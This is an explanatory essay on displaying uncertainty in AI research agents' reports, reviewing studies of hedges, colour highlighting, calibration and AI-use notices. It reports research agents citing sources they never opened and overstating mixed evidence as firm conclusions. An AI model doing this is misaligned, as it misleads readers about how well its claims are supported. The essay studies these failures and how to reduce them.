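Suppose a report contains the sentence "Heat pumps cut household heating bills by 30 per cent." This invented version states four different doubts about it:

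> A survey of one town found that heat pumps cut heating bills by 30 per cent, though the figures in its main table may also include hot water. A heat pump manufacturer paid for the survey. Five surveys of other towns found savings of about 10 per cent. Searches in English found no figures for flats.

| Kind of uncertainty | In the sample | What the reader can do |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the agent read the source correctly | The table may include hot water | Open the survey and look at the table |
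| Whether the source is reliable | A manufacturer paid for it | Look for an independent survey |
| Whether sources disagree | Five surveys found about 10 per cent | Compare the towns, or use the whole range |
| What the agent looked for and didn't find | No figures for flats | Search in other languages, or ask an installer |

A label such as "60 per cent confident" could refer to any of these doubts, and the reader wouldn't know which one to act on. But the full version is more than five times as long as the original sentence, so an agent can't write every claim this way without padding the report.

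Wu and colleagues' checking prompt distinguishes between some of these doubts. Under the prompt, neither failing to open a page nor finding a different result under different conditions counts as evidence against a claim. For example, a survey of new houses that finds a saving of 10 per cent doesn't refute a survey of draughty houses that finds 30 per cent.

### Ways to display it

A report can hedge its wording, as in "heat pumps may cut bills by up to 30 per cent". The hedge stays in the sentence when someone pastes it into an email, but readers can't tell from "may" why the claim is uncertain. A report can also add a confidence level, such as "low" or "60 per cent", after each claim, or use colour to mark only the weak ones. Readers can quickly find coloured claims on a long page, but the colour is often lost when someone copies the text.

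A list of the weakest claims at the start of a report would help readers decide what to check. In the earlier example of a report with 100 claims, 20 of them wrong, a reader who checks 10 at random finds 2 errors on average. If the agent lists the 10 claims with the least support, and 6 of those are wrong, she can find 6 errors in the same time by checking the list. However, the other 90 claims contain 14 errors, so they are 84 per cent accurate, little better than the 80 per cent for the whole report. She would be wrong to assume that every claim off the list is correct.

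Hedged wording and colour coding can only mark claims that appear in the report, so gaps in the evidence need a separate statement. This could list the search terms used, the languages searched and the pages that wouldn't open. Software can copy most of these details from the agent's log without relying on a model's assessment of its own work.

Even a simple count from the log could be informative. A note at the top of each report could give the share of cited sources that the agent had opened, which would need no estimate of confidence. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) had language models with web search write cited reports. OpenAI's GPT Luna 5.6 opened 95 of the 496 documents it cited, or 19 per cent, and otherwise worked almost entirely from short search extracts. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 opened 34 of 1,458, or 2 per cent.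 Each model wrote about two thirds of its 65 reports without opening any cited page.

### Where a confidence figure comes from

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. A designer can use the probability of "30" in "30 per cent" as a confidence figure. But that probability measures how likely the model was to write "30", not whether the claim is true. A model that copies a wrong figure from a web page can give it a high probability, because the page makes that figure the obvious continuation.

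Another method is to ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. If 8 answers out of 10 put the saving at 30 per cent, the confidence figure is 80 per cent. *Towards Trustworthy Report Generation* (Yuan, Wang and Lei, 2026) cites research in which combining several answers improved calibration. However, writing a whole report ten times would cost about ten times as much, and if all ten runs find the same bad survey, their answers will agree and the confidence figure will be too high.

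A designer can also ask the model how confident it is. *DualStake* (2026) describes a research agent that rates its confidence after each search and again after its final answer. The last two ratings rest on the same evidence, so a gap between them would suggest that writing the answer changed the model's confidence. According to Yuan and colleagues, models without further training often overrate their own answers.

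Yuan and colleagues use a search model with a component trained to score how well the material collected so far supports the current conclusion. They say the score doesn't directly estimate the probability that the answer is right, although a reader would probably take 8 out of 10 to mean roughly that.

One of their examples casts doubt on the ratings. The agent was researching an investor's principles, and a search result listed three of them in one sentence. The agent rated its confidence at 3. It then opened that result, which contained the same sentence and nothing else, and raised the rating to 8.

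To measure calibration, researchers often group answers by stated confidence and find the gap in each group between average confidence and the share of right answers. The expected calibration error (ECE) averages these gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = Σ (answers in group / all answers) × |average confidence − share right|

If a model gives 50 answers with 90 per cent confidence and 50 with 60 per cent, and gets 30 right in each group, its confidence is 30 points too high in the first group and accurate in the second. The average gap is 15 points, so the error is 0.15. On a normalized version of this measure, where zero is perfect, Yuan's model scored 0.34 on a set of difficult search questions, the best of the seven models tested. Claude 4 Sonnet scored 0.36 and GPT-4o scored 0.39.

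Yuan and colleagues did not measure calibration on reports, which have no answer key. In their system, GPT-4o writes the report from the search model's findings, so a rating that fits a finding may not fit the sentence GPT-4o bases on it. They claim in their abstract that the method increases users' trust, but their experiments involved no readers, and more trust would be an improvement only if the reports were trustworthy.

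### Overstated conclusions in full reports

Singha Roy and colleagues assessed calibration in full reports by comparing the strength of each conclusion with the evidence in the cited documents. They call it "smoothing" when a model turns mixed evidence into a firm conclusion. One agent searches the documents for passages that support a conclusion, and a second searches for passages that limit or contradict it. An LLM judge then scores the conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5 (a fundamentally misleading claim).

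In one report, a model wrote that a method for training AI on several institutions' data "fundamentally resolves" the differences between their data while "strictly preserving" privacy. The evidence showed only that the method reduces both problems, and the claim scored 5. Many smoothed claims could pass an ordinary citation check because some of the cited evidence supports them.

The researchers tested seven systems on four sets of questions and counted a conclusion as materially misleading if it scored 3 or more. The share of misleading conclusions ranged from 23 per cent for GPT Luna 5.6 on one set to 93 per cent for Gemini Deep Research on another. Gemini also wrote the longest reports, but among reports from the same system, longer ones were only slightly more overstated.

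They then tried to reduce the overstatement in reports by two of the models. They added instructions to match each claim to its evidence, supplied the full text of the documents the model had cited, or did both. The table shows the share of conclusions that still scored 3 or more.

| Version | GPT Luna 5.6 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search only | 29% | 61% |
| Web search and instructions | 26% | 44% |
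| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents and instructions | 12% | 25% |

Asking a model to be careful evidently helps much more when it also has the text containing the qualifications. The two changes together made the reports 30 to 40 per cent longer, partly because the model added conditions that the first version had left out.

The shares depend heavily on the judge. A person who scored 73 of the claims agreed with only 62 per cent of the judge's verdicts that a claim was materially misleading. Two people scoring the same claims also often differed by a point, so some of the disagreement comes from the task itself. The fall after both changes is large enough to be convincing, but nobody tested whether readers of the revised reports came away with accurate beliefs.

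### How readers respond to hedges

Small differences in wording can greatly change how often people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured this reliance after different opening phrases.

| Opening phrase | People relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| I'm not sure, maybe it's | 4% |
| I'm pretty sure it's | 52% |
| I would answer it's | 68% |
| I'm pretty confident it's | 84% |
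| I'm completely sure it's | 92% |

Reliance differed by 32 points between "pretty sure" and "pretty confident", although the two phrases mean almost the same thing. "Pretty sure" even produced less reliance than "I would answer", which expresses no particular confidence. A designer who wants to express a figure such as 70 per cent in words therefore has to test the words on readers first.

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, gave 404 people in the United States eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any sources they liked. Three of the four groups also saw short answers from a fictional AI search engine, which got half of the questions right. Two of these groups saw hedges on a random half of the answers. One group's hedges were in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems") and the other's were in general terms ("It's not clear, but it seems").

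| Group | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly | Wish to use the AI (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |
| AI with general hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | – |

First-person hedges reduced agreement and raised accuracy. General hedges seemed to have similar but smaller effects, which could be due to chance. Even people who saw first-person hedges did slightly worse than people who had no AI.

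These hedges gave no information about which answers were wrong, so they worked by making people more cautious. That is useful only when an AI is wrong often enough. In the first-person group, a hedge raised accuracy by 8.4 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 3.0 points when it was right. If w is the share of the AI's answers that are wrong, random hedges help when

8.4 × w > 3.0 × (1 − w)

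which is when w is above about 26 per cent. For general hedges, the threshold is about 43 per cent. These thresholds are rough, because chance affects all the differences, but random hedges could easily do harm in a report that is 90 per cent accurate. Hedges that follow the model's confidence are more promising, since Steyvers and colleagues found that matching the wording to it narrowed the gap between readers' confidence and the model's accuracy.

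Hedges had no clear effect on how often people clicked the AI's links. But people reported doing their own web search 34 per cent of the time after a first-person hedge, compared with 23 per cent after an unhedged answer.

A pilot study from Seoul National University, presented at a workshop in November 2025, found a much larger effect on checking. In *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, Sohn, Hong and Park had six people answer trivia questions with a chatbot. A button opened a source that either supported the answer or had nothing to do with it. Participants opened the source 70 per cent of the time when the answer began with "I'm not sure" and 30 per cent when it didn't. After looking at the source, they accepted 58 per cent of answers when it matched and 16 per cent when it was irrelevant.

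A study of six people is far too small to settle anything, and the paper reports no significance tests. Its figures are also hard to reconcile. Combined with the overall acceptance rates, they imply that people who didn't open the source accepted about 99 per cent of answers with an irrelevant source but only 62 per cent of those with a matching one. These people had no obvious way to tell the two apart without opening the source.

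### Coloured highlighting

*Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) tested colour highlighting on 120 people. Participants used an AI search tool built on GPT-3 to compare pairs of SUVs and choose the one with more cargo space for its length. One group saw plain text. The second saw measurements in red if their token probability was 50 per cent or less, and the third also saw the other measurements in green.

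All three groups did well on two easy comparisons. On a third, harder one, where the tool tended to give wrong measurements, 26 per cent of people chose correctly with plain text, 53 per cent with red only and 58 per cent with both colours. Highlighting also led more people to search again. Among those who began by asking the tool to compare the two vehicles directly, 15 of 31 with highlighting made a useful second search on the hard comparison, compared with 2 of 19 without it.

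The experiment shows what highlighting can achieve when the colours are accurate. The researchers supplied the tool with the correct measurements for every search except the first one in the hard task, so red marked many of the errors and searching again could easily fix them. In a real report, a wrong figure may appear in green, and a second search may return it again.

The effect of highlighting also depends on what the colour marks. Vasconcelos and colleagues had earlier tried highlighting on AI-written code. According to Spatharioti and colleagues, highlighting the code that programmers were likely to edit worked better than highlighting tokens the model had given a low probability. The equivalent for a report would be to highlight the claims that a careful editor would probably change.

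### Notices about the use of AI

*Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026) studied notices on news articles of 250 to 300 words. The notices disclosed that journalists had used AI, not how uncertain the articles were. Everyone first read articles without a notice. One group then saw a one-line notice on each article, while the other saw a detailed notice that explained what the AI had done and said that a human had reviewed the text. After each article, readers could spend a token to see the logo and headline of its source.

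| Measure | No notice | One line | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles whose source people checked | 31% | 42% | 46% |
| Trust in the article (out of 15) | 10.3 | 10.4 | 9.9 |
| Sessions after which people would subscribe | 50% | 44% | 28% |

With detailed notices, trust fell for lifestyle articles but hardly changed for political ones. The rise in checking is weaker evidence than it looks because the articles without notices always came first, so people may have checked more later because they had got used to the tokens. In interviews, 22 people gave interest in the topic as a reason for checking, and 19 gave trust. People also can't confirm a claim by glancing at a logo and headline.

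### Warnings that readers ignore

Prajod and colleagues recruited 40 people but analysed data from only 34, because the other six had missed or not read at least one of the notices. Each notice was at the top of a one-page article, and the researchers had told participants to read it. Some participants expected people to skip long notices, as they do with requests to accept cookies.

Readers also have good reason to ignore hedges that appear everywhere. Suppose again that 20 of a report's 100 claims are wrong. If the agent hedges 25 claims, including 15 of the wrong ones, a hedged claim has a 60 per cent chance of being wrong and an unhedged one about 7 per cent. If it hedges 90 claims, including 19 of the wrong ones, the chances are 21 and 10 per cent. The second report gives readers much less help in deciding what to check.

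### Caveats that look like rigour

Readers may also take a caveat as a sign of careful work. A few people in the medical experiment thought the AI hedged to "appear more human, encourage confidence, and appear thoughtful", or to avoid liability. Half of Prajod's 34 participants said they would think better of news outlets that disclosed their use of AI, though two worried that outlets might try to look trustworthy by misstating how much they used it.

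The wording of a hedge affects what readers blame for the uncertainty. Kim and colleagues found that people more often blamed the AI after "I'm not sure", and a hard question or conflicting information after "It's not clear". If an agent has read only a search extract and writes "It is not clear whether heat pumps save money", readers may conclude that experts disagree.

A specific caveat is harder to include just for appearance than a vague one such as "results may vary", which nobody can check. A reader can check the statement that five of six surveys found a saving of about 10 per cent, and may find that it is wrong.

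### Whether makers would lose users

A company that labels its weak claims may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. People who saw first-person hedges were less keen to use the AI, although that was sensible with a system that was wrong half the time. Highlighting may deter people less. Average ratings of the search experience were 4.2 out of 5 with plain text, 3.9 with only red highlighting and 3.7 with both colours, but chance could explain the differences.

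People may also want warnings that discourage them from subscribing. Of Prajod's 34 participants, 22 preferred the detailed notice to the one-line version, even though it was associated with fewer subscriptions. Fifteen suggested a short, expandable notice. That would suit a long report, but few readers click on sources and they may not click on warnings either, so doubts that could change a decision should stay in the text.

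### Designs tested on full-length reports

Readers in these experiments saw only short answers and one-page articles, although two of the designs have produced full-length reports. An LLM judge scored the reports that Singha Roy's models wrote when given instructions and full documents. Yuan's agent, which attaches confidence ratings to claims, scored 34.1 for report quality on DeepResearch Bench, compared with 46.5 for OpenAI's research tool and 48.9 for Google's. The low score may be due more to GPT-4o, which wrote the text, than to the ratings.

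Readers of a full report would have to take in many more hedges than people in the medical experiment, who saw four in about 20 minutes. GPT-5's research reports averaged 142 statements, so hedging one in five would produce about 28 hedges, many in passages that people skim. Researchers could test which display works best by giving different groups the same report with plain text, coloured claims or an opening list, then counting how many of the report's known errors people repeat when they summarise it.
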